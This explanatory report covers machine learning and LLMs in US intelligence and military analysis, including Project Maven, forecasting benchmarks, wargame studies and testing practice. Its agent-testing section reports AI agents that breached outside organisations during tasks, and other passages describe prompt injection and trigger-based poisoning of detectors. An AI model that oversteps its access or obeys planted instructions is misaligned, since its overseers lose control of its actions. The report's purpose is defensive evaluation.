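# AI-driven analysis in military and intelligence agencies, and the competition to field it first

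## Intelligence analysis and what machines now do in it

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that a government or military commander can use. Since 2017, US armed forces and intelligence agencies have used machine learning in this work, first to find objects in drone video, later to search, translate and summarise text, and now to draft parts of reports and suggest targets. Other states are doing the same, and officials often defend the speed of the change by pointing to rivals, especially China. Most public evidence is American, and it comes largely from officials who run the programmes and companies that sell to them. Outsiders have checked little of it.

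### From a question to a finished report

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides the work of 18 agencies and offices into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five, leaving out evaluation. To see how these steps work, suppose the White House wants a report on whether a hostile state is about to move missile launchers to its border.

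In the first step, tasking, officials who coordinate work on that state identify gaps in what the agencies already know and request collection to fill them. A satellite then photographs the launchers' garrison, a listening station records radio traffic, and an intelligence officer meets a source in the defence ministry. Analysts call this material raw intelligence because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly. Specialists then process it into usable form. They prepare the images, decode and translate the messages, and write up the source's account with enough context for a stranger to follow it.

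An analyst now weighs the evidence together: the garages are empty, there is radio traffic about fuel deliveries, and the source speaks of an exercise. The analyst writes that the state is probably preparing an exercise and not a deployment, explains why, and says what evidence would change that view. A judgement like this about what is happening, why, or what will happen next is called an assessment. Finished intelligence is the reviewed product that presents assessments to a decision-maker.

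Much of the quality control happens between draft and release, a stage that isn't a separate step in the official cycle. In coordination, the analyst sends the draft to colleagues in other agencies, who may ask for changes or record a disagreement. In review, managers and editors check the draft against tradecraft standards, which cover sourcing, uncertainty, alternative explanations and argument. The standards have a basis in law. *Objectivity*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), recounts that Congress told the office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations and drawn from all available sources. The office wrote the standards into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised them in 2015. ODNI's *ICD 203* also calls for "excellence, integrity, and rigor" in analysts'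 thinking and defines the role of an ombuds for analysis.

The report then goes to the people who asked for it, perhaps as an item in the President's Daily Brief, and their follow-up questions start the cycle again. Critics of the cycle have long complained that real analysis is less orderly. An analyst may ask for a new satellite pass while still writing the report, and in a crisis raw reporting can reach a minister before any assessment does.

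The launcher report is a strategic assessment, which covers intentions and likely events for a reader who is deciding on policy. Targeting intelligence is narrower. A staff planning a strike needs a vehicle's identity, its exact coordinates, the time it was last seen and a picture of what stands nearby. Strategic judgments are much harder to score, whether an analyst or a machine makes them, because a government's intention to attack may stay in dispute for decades, while a sharper image can often settle whether a vehicle was a launcher.

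### Detectors, language models and agents

A computer-vision detector finds objects in images. People first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures and give each box a label, such as "truck" or "launcher". Training then adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network until its own boxes and labels come close to the human ones. The network then produces a list of boxes for each new image, each with a label and a score, and the software displays those that score above a threshold the operator sets.

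Raising the threshold makes the system miss more real launchers, while lowering it produces more false alarms. Engineers track precision, the share of alerts that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the system finds. High precision is hard to achieve when the objects are rare. Suppose a detector searches 100,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a launcher. If it finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles, it produces 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are right.

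Detectors also have trouble with anything unlike their training images, such as snow, fresh camouflage, a new camera angle or a well-made decoy. Their confidence scores may stay high even then. A network can only assign the classes people gave it, so it may label an unfamiliar fuel tanker as a launcher.

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because developers train these models on very large and varied collections of writing, the same model can translate an intercepted message, summarise a folder of reports and draft a paragraph. An agency can also attach a search program that finds relevant documents and places passages from them before the user's question,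 so that the answer can draw on reports that were not in the training data.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. An LLM can give a wrong date or cite a nonexistent report as fluently as it states a fact. Its summaries can also contain less obvious errors, such as dropping a "possibly", treating two sources that repeat one rumour as independent confirmation, or omitting the single report that contradicts the others. If a question assumes that an attack will happen, the answer tends to assume it too.

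An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, such as listing every launcher movement this month and comparing them with last year's exercise. The LLM writes the next step, often a request to search a database. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the LLM's input. This repeats until the LLM's output marks the task complete or the run hits a limit.

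Agents inherit the errors of LLMs and add new ones. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task correctly about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). If it searches the wrong province at step three, everything after that is wrong, but the final table may still look complete. Agents also read text from outside sources, so an adversary can plant instructions in a document or web page that the agent then follows as if its user had typed them. If an agent can send messages or change records, its errors can lead to wrong actions as well as wrong text.

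### AI-assisted and machine-generated analysis

Any of these systems can contribute to a report, whether a person or software writes it. In AI-assisted analysis, a person uses AI output but makes the judgement themselves. The analyst in the launcher case might use a detector to count empty garages and read an LLM's translation of the radio traffic, then reach a view and write it down. Machine-generated analysis is a product, or a stated part of one, that software makes without a person writing or editing it.

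A report signed by a person can be either machine-generated or AI-assisted. It is machine-generated if an officer reads an LLM's draft and approves it unchanged, and AI-assisted if an analyst starts from that draft, goes back to the sources and rewrites the judgement. The resulting documents can look alike, so readers depend on the agency to label them. By September 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and location data for the US government, was saying that intelligence he called "100 percent machine-generated" would begin to reach military commanders by June 2026.

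### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The NGA director was talking about Maven, the best-documented case of these tools in military use. Maven began as a response to a backlog of drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, says that in Iraq and Afghanistan US drones carried more cameras than the military had trained analysts to watch, and that some round-the-clock footage went unreviewed. Breaking Defense also reported in 2017 that the volume of video was overwhelming analysts. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), a report on a speech by the project's first head, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, says that hiring another 1,000 analysts is neither realistic nor feasible. Satellites pose the same problem on a larger scale. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one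 analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery.

Worry about China's progress in military AI gave Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, a second reason to found Project Maven. His founding memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), names no country and refers only to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". It gave the team the modest first job of automating part of the work on drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organise data labelling, find computing power, and fit detection algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

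According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Project Maven team started with six people and had tools in use against the Islamic State within months. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said that the first detectors would cover 38 classes of object and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon. The Bulletin reported strong praise from military users, which is some evidence that the tools helped but does not show their precision or recall.

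Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, stepped in soon after and became the main contractor. Its main contribution was a platform that combines detections with other information a commander might want. Cukor, who ran the project, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such tools his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He was speaking from memory and gave no measurements.

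The Pentagon began dividing Project Maven in 2022. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported friction with Congress over the move, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery work in January 2023. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, paid for licences to Palantir's platform and managed the platform's text functions. Both NGA's imagery program and the Palantir platform have since been called Maven, and many accounts treat them as one.

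| | NGA Maven | Maven Smart System (MSS) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Computer-vision models for satellite images and video | A platform that combines intelligence and manages targets |
| What the user gets | Detected objects, with class and location | A shared map, target lists, options for a strike, answers from an LLM |
| Who is responsible | NGA, since January 2023 | Palantir builds it; the CDAO oversees it under an order of March 2026 |
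| Program of record | Since November 2023 | Ordered in March 2026, with a deadline of September 2026 |

A program of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget, so the last row bears on each system's funding and how long it is likely to last. When NGA's models find a vehicle in an image, MSS draws a yellow box around it on a map, where a person can confirm the label, compare aircraft that could strike it and pass on the order. MSS also takes in much more than NGA's detections. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting cited by CSIS. Far less information is available on accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says its models match or exceed human performance at detection, classification and tracking, but gives no test results.

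LLMs came later, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Company documents that CSIS reviewed describe tools for questioning uploaded documents, building assistants with access to an organisation's own data, and making LLM-powered functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, has said that an LLM can also take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Using the two technologies together combines their errors. If the LLM receives only the list of detections, for example, it has no image against which to check a falsely detected launcher. Anthropic's Claude has served as the LLM, although the company and the Pentagon entered a dispute in 2026 over the terms of use.

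In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract that opened MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered in a letter that the platform be made permanent. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Feinberg gave the Pentagon 30 days to move oversight of "Maven" from NGA to the CDAO and handed future contracting with Palantir to the Army. CSIS specifies that the letter moved oversight of MSS, which does not mean that NGA lost its imagery models. Feinberg also asked for a study of placing the platform permanently in a possible new office for joint command and control, the long-running effort to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the services.

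It is unclear whether MSS met its September deadline. In late November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to a directive to make MSS a program of record. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs it inside the CDAO, which by then had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office.

The platform has spread well beyond analysts. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine command may now use the platform, and that officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026), an account of remarks by the head of the CDAO, lists logistics,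 force readiness and budgeting data among its current uses. These counts are the Pentagon's own. They measure how widely people use MSS, but don't show whether analysts relied on the pages it processed or even opened them.

### Who is competing, and for what

American officials who speak of competition in this field usually mean China, even when, like Work in 2017, they write only of adversaries. Companies also compete for contracts and for a place on classified networks. When Cukor said in 2017 that "we are in an AI arms race", he was referring to the big internet firms. Fielding a system means putting it into operational use. The use of MSS in the 2026 war with Iran was fielding, whereas Palantir's 2023 video of an AI assistant proposing courses of action was a demonstration of planned features. A state fields first if it reaches operational use before its rival, and it has a first-mover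 advantage if it gains a lasting benefit from doing so. It gains no such advantage if the rival catches up before the lead has made any difference.

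## Choosing what work to give a machine, and testing it

An agency that hopes to field a system before a rival must decide which parts of an analyst's job the system will do. People can spot wrong output much more easily in some parts than in others.

### From counting vehicles to forecasting

In the launcher case, detecting and counting objects is the easiest work to check, because an analyst can open the image and count the vehicles in the garrison. Translation takes more effort to check. A second linguist can compare the English version of a radio message with the original, though linguists may disagree about slang or tone. Searching and summarising are harder still, because the worst errors are omissions. Somebody has to read all 400 reports, or at least a sample, to find out whether a summary of them left out the one that mattered.

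Drafting comes next, because a reviewer can trace each sentence to a source but must also decide whether the evidence supports "probably" or only "possibly", and experienced reviewers differ on that. Explanations of intent are harder still to check, since a hostile government's purpose may not appear in any document the agency could collect, and its leaders may not have made up their minds. Forecasting comes last because nobody can check a forecast when the reader needs it. An agency can eventually score forecasts that have a date and a clear definition, and over hundreds of questions it can learn how good a forecasting system is. It may never learn that about a system that explains intent.

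Officials describe machine work as routine mainly for the easier tasks in this order. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser on the US Army's intelligence staff, told a conference in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem". *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Damchik also credited AI with faster research and database queries. But he said automated analysis "doesn't exist today" because analysis is partly an art.

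In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. This can be consistent with Damchik's statement, though it seems to contradict it, because a project may be a pilot, a search tool or a program for the personnel office. The account of Ellis's speech doesn't show how many of the 300 had reached daily use. Most of the tools he described for analysts were still to come. They would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, sort incoming material and flag trends. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. An agency could have hundreds of such tools and still have no system that weighs evidence and reaches an assessment alone, which is what Damchik seems to mean by analysis. Ellis also mentioned the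 CIA's first machine-written report, but that was a single product. Neither Ellis nor Damchik gave an error rate.

Studies from outside government show a similar split. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in cyber investigation and in open-source intelligence, which uses publicly or commercially available information. In one study, GPT-4o answered 91.25% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72.24% for 30 human experts. In another, researchers tested LLMs on a reproduction of threat analysts' work, which involves sifting unstructured reports, searching for more and writing up the findings. No LLM met analysts' standards for report quality or for describing complex attackers. An agency that picked a model by its multiple-choice score would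 learn little about how well the model could do analysts' work.

### Four questions before handing work over

Before it gives a machine a task, an agency needs to know whether people can check the output, what harm each kind of error could do, how much material there is to analyze, and whether an adversary can plant inputs.

Checking a machine's work has to take less effort than doing the work by hand. A linguist who must retranslate every message to check the machine's version has saved no time, and in a busy week may accept that version unchecked. Software designers can make checking easier, for example by linking each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. Such links make invented claims easy to catch but help much less in finding omissions.

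The harm done by a detector's errors depends on how it is used. In warning, a missed launcher could leave a government unprepared, while a false alarm takes half a minute of an analyst's time. In targeting, a false alarm could lead a crew to fire on a fuel tanker and its driver. The same software therefore needs a low alert threshold for warning and a high one for targeting, and a test result from one use is weak evidence of how well it will perform in the other.

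Agencies usually bring in a machine to handle volume, but at high volume even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose engineers improve the earlier launcher detector, cutting its false alarms from 1% of empty tiles to 0.1% and raising its recall from 90% to 95%. The agency then searches a whole province, 1,000,000 image tiles of which 100 hold a launcher. The detector finds 95 of the launchers but also raises about 1,000 false alerts, 0.1% of the 999,900 empty tiles. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 alerts are right, a precision near 9%. That is hardly better than in the earlier example, because launchers are ten times rarer in this search. To reach 50% precision, the engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 empty tiles.

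A precision of 9% is very good for a search. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each tile would need more than 8,000 hours to view the million tiles, but only about nine hours to view the alerts. The same precision would be disastrous for a list of targets, since roughly nine entries in ten would be wrong. A second source can help if its errors are independent of the first. If a radar check confirms 95% of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alerts, about 90 real launchers and 10 false ones remain, for a precision of 90%. The gain disappears if the enemy has built decoys that fool both sensors.

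Real searches are at least this lopsided. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, estimated that the objects his agency must identify fill about 0.02% of the field of view, and said that their owners are often trying to hide them. He wanted several overlapping sources before calling an identification certain. As evidence of progress, he said that latency, the delay in getting detections out of the models, had improved by 80% in a year. But a detector that runs five times as fast also produces false alarms five times as fast, so the figure doesn't measure how many alerts are right.

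Unlike most office work, intelligence analysis has to contend with adversaries who plant misleading inputs. An adversary can park plywood launchers in a garrison or send false radio messages, as armies did long before AI. It can publish twenty web pages about a military exercise that never happened, which a search program retrieves and an LLM summarises as if twenty sources agreed. It can hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. It can also poison a model if it can get material into the training data. For example, a detector trained on enough doctored images might ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. Human analysts fall for planted material too, but they don't all fall for the same thing, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect every office that uses it.

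Published work on these systems has largely not addressed this problem. The studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed include attacks that insert false facts into the linked databases that cyber analysts use, and misinformation that spreads through open-source communities. Yet none of the papers that presented a system tested it against the matching attack. Every evaluation of an agent took place under benign conditions, so the reported success rates apply when nobody is trying to deceive the software.

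Based on these questions, counting vehicles in a garrison is a good task for a machine, provided someone looks at the alerts and watches for decoys. Judging why the vehicles left is a poor one, because nobody can check the answer soon, a mistake could contribute to a war, there are few such judgments to make, and the adversary controls much of the evidence.

### LLMs against expert forecasters

Forecasting is the one kind of judgement with a large public record of scores, and LLMs have improved at it quickly. Most contests use the Brier score, where lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines it as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

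ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of yes/no questions about future events. About half come from templates filled with data series, such as counts of armed clashes or share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the best LLM, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) scored 0.081, where lower is better, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 points, about a year of progress, and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026.

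The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, is a system built around several LLMs. It generates sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines the models' forecasts. Comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of the size observed. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. A larger weakness, which the institute itself lists, is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions, a method that becomes less reliable with time.

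Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses that weakness, arguing that the machines have been compared with a snapshot. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A different problem is that entrants can see the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (Dominus, 2026), reports that 442 of the forecasters tested scored worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market price, which an agency would not have for a secret question.

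The forecasting website Metaculus runs the fairer comparison, because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions in the same season. In the table, zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
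| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots, and the difference between them was far smaller than the ordinary variation from question to question. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team made up of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency that buys an ordinary system should not expect it to perform as well as the best ones.

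Results from single contests are noisier, but they support the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that LLMs couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close.

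Knowing how sure to be is a separate skill. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 (lower is better), not far below the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. The paper cites scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on similar questions and says their stated probabilities differ from real frequencies by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, much less than the models' do. Those human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Stated confidence matters in intelligence work because a reader may act on "almost certain" but wait on "likely".

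### LLMs in simulated crises

Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI developers, tried to measure directly what a model would recommend to a government, which forecasting contests don't show. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), they had specialists write 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each offered two or three possible responses. In some escalation scenarios, for instance, the middle option was a threat or show of force. The researchers turned these scenarios into 66,473 questions by swapping country names in and out.

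A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The 2025 version also found that models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

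The questions in CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* have no right answers, according to the researchers, so the results measure the models' leanings, not their accuracy. The eight models tested date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The method will stay useful longer than the ranking, because a tester who changes only the name of the country and gets different advice has found a bias without having to know which advice was correct. The paper concludes that using off-the-shelf models for national security decisions remains high-risk. The scores support a warning about untested use, but they don't show how often an experienced official would accept a bad recommendation.

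In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then issued a public signal and picked a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once, choosing their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

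Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in its four open-ended games against other models, and lost all four. It won six of eight games with a deadline and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games and two of six with a deadline.

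The rules explain some of this. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. Heavy escalation was therefore often the way to win, and a model could arrive at it by following the incentives. Payne based the two states on the early Cold War and described one leader to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The game also had an accident rule that sometimes raised a move to a higher level of escalation, and this rule accounts for both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. No human players took part, so it is impossible to say whether 95% is higher than people would produce under the same rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample and that the deadlines and scenarios varied together, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate.

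For analysts, the models' predictions are the more useful part of the study. On a ladder that runs up to 1,000 points, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves in open-ended games missed by an average of 85, which is fairly close. The forecasts failed when behaviour changed. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of threats without action in its notes and predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 launched an expanded nuclear campaign. Warning analysts are there to catch a sudden break after a long run of restraint, and human analysts have also missed such breaks many times.

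### How far public results carry over to classified work

The forecasting results carry over best to intelligence work when the test questions resemble the agency's own. ForecastBench includes questions based on counts of armed conflict, which are similar to an agency's questions about whether fighting in a province will pass some level by March. LLMs nearly match superforecasters on such questions, which is a good reason to try LLM forecasts inside an agency.

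They carry over less well to the launcher case. The Metaculus bots work from public news, which the hostile state doesn't usually write to mislead them. A classified file contains fewer sources, and the hostile state may have planted some of them. The question may also have no clear resolution, as when launchers return to their garrison and nobody can tell whether the state called off an attack or finished an exercise. A minister given a forecast of 70% will also want to know the reasons for it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, while Good Judgment's clients need probabilities across several outcomes and an explanation.

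Secret reporting might also help a machine more than public news does, which would make the public scores too pessimistic. An agency can test this by writing 200 dated questions about the regions it covers, giving its analysts and the system the same classified file, recording both sets of probabilities in advance, and scoring them as the outcomes become known. Results from games such as Payne's carry over least, because a change in the scoring could change the machine's behaviour. The games can still reveal weak points, such as the effect of a deadline, that an agency can then test on its own material.

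### Testing a system before use

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends evaluating models before deployment and routinely testing and auditing them. A test can begin with past cases from the agency's archive that the developers did not use for training or tuning. Testers give the system only the reporting that analysts had at the time and compare its output with what later became clear. They should include periods when nothing happened, which archives document less thoroughly than crises, because a system that always predicted a crisis would do well on a test containing only crises.

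An LLM may score too well on old cases, however, because its training data may contain the outcome. Telling it to ignore what came later doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the answers. Search tools can also leak the outcome through web pages with wrong dates. *AIA Forecaster* reported a score of 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, but on questions that had already closed. The synthesis notes that 1.65% of AIA Forecaster's search results leaked information and that its live trial covered only 64 questions. Testers therefore need a second round with events later than the model's training data, preferably ones that haven't happened when the system answers.

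The next step is to measure precision and recall on material with a realistic share of launchers. If a supplier tests the earlier example's detector on 1,000 tiles with a launcher and 1,000 without, the detector will raise 950 correct alerts and about one false one, a precision of 99.9%. In the province, where launchers are much rarer, the same detector has a precision of 9%. For summaries and drafts, the equivalent test is to count invented claims and missing reports. Published figures are of little help. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed list invented content as a concern, but only one open-source intelligence system had a measured rate, which was 4% under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

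If the system states probabilities, testers check its calibration by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. About 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance should happen. If only 55 do, the system is overconfident, and a simple statistical correction may fix much of the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Metaculus work in which such a correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. Small groups are unreliable, though, because with 20 forecasts at 70%, anything from 10 to 18 events would be consistent with perfect calibration.

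The testers then ask the same questions again, both verbatim and reworded, to check whether anything besides the evidence affects the assessment. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation about military uses on another day, it gave a different list for no apparent reason. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which small changes in wording altered the course of action that models recommended in a wargame. For the launcher case, testers might ask "Why is the state preparing to attack?" and "Is the state preparing to attack?", swap in another country's name, or add that the minister needs an answer in ten minutes.

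Planted deception needs a separate test. Testers take a case with a known answer and add one forged report, then five, then twenty, and record how many it takes to change the output. They do the same with decoys in images and with instructions hidden in documents. It helps to give analysts the same altered files, to compare the machine with the people who would otherwise do the work. Passing a test is weaker evidence against poisoned training data, because a model that fails only when it meets a particular painted mark will pass every test that lacks the mark. The agency then has to rely on knowing where the data came from and who could have changed them.

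A detector that has learned its training images too closely can fail on unfamiliar terrain. If developers cut one satellite image into tiles and divide the tiles at random between training and testing, near copies of the same scene end up in both, and the score comes out too high. Testers should set aside whole regions, seasons and sensors for the test. They should try a detector trained on desert garrisons on images of snow, forest and a crowded port before anyone uses it in those settings. Their report should give a result for each setting, because an average can hide a bad one. Text systems need the same kind of testing on rare languages and an unfamiliar army's jargon.

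An agency needs to repeat the whole test after each model update, since a new version may score better overall but worse on the one task the agency cares about. A model that isn't updated can also become less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark in which accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. The agency therefore also needs a fixed date for retesting, and it has to keep some test cases secret from the supplier so that nobody can tune the next version to them.

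### How many trials are enough

A small test with no errors is limited evidence of a low error rate. If a system makes an error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if testers see no errors in 300 trials, they can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after *n* trials without an error is roughly 3 divided by *n*. One error in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

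A limit of 1% may be fine for sorting mail but is too high for a system that handles large volumes. At the 6 million pages a day that officials report for MSS, an error rate of 1% per page would mean 60,000 faulty pages daily. Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. The trials must also resemble the work. Three hundred tiles from one garrison on one sunny morning are so alike that they count as closer to one trial than to 300.

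Recall is also hard to measure precisely, because only real launchers count towards it and they are scarce. If a detector finds 95 of 100 launchers in a test, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, however many empty tiles the test included. For rare events such as preparations for a surprise attack, the archive may hold only a dozen cases, and more computing power can't add real ones. Testers can build artificial cases, but those reflect what the builders expect an attack to look like. Tests on this scale also need skilled staff, and the Pentagon has cut its own testing office.

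### Extra tests for agents

An agent can complete its task correctly and still do something unauthorised along the way, so testing its final answer isn't enough. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company found in July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers breaches of outside organisations by Anthropic's models.

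Testers should therefore write down in advance which databases an agent may open, which records it may change and whom it may contact, and then log every action it takes. Some tasks should be impossible to finish within those limits. If the only report on a launcher is in a compartment that the user has no clearance for, the agent should report that the search failed. An agent that gets into the compartment fails the test even if its answer is correct. Other tasks should contain a planted instruction, such as a line in a foreign news article with an order to forward the file to an outside address. The rule about clean trials applies here as well, so after 300 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred.

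The test environment needs barriers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, because whether the agent stays inside is part of what is being tested. The agent's credentials should work only on test copies of databases, and the network should block outside connections. After these tests, an agency can give the agent read-only access, and let it send messages or alter records only after a separate round of tests, because a reviewer can't undo those actions by correcting a draft.

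## Bringing commercial models onto classified networks

Once a system passes an agency's tests, the agency still has to install it on the classified network that holds its secret reporting. Agencies buy most of their LLMs from companies, so they depend on those companies for updates and for permission to use the models as they wish. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over that permission while Anthropic's model Claude was running in the Pentagon's Maven Smart System (MSS).

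### Contract and security approval

Signing a contract can now be the quickest step. By July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September 2026 that choosing a vendor now takes days instead of months, according to ExecutiveGov. He credited flexible agreements that avoid many ordinary purchasing rules, and an online marketplace where companies submit short videos rather than long proposals.

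Security approval takes much longer. A company first needs a clearance to handle secret work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The cloud service that runs the model also needs its own authorisation. The one granted for Claude in June 2025 was the highest available for unclassified work, but it did not cover secret material.

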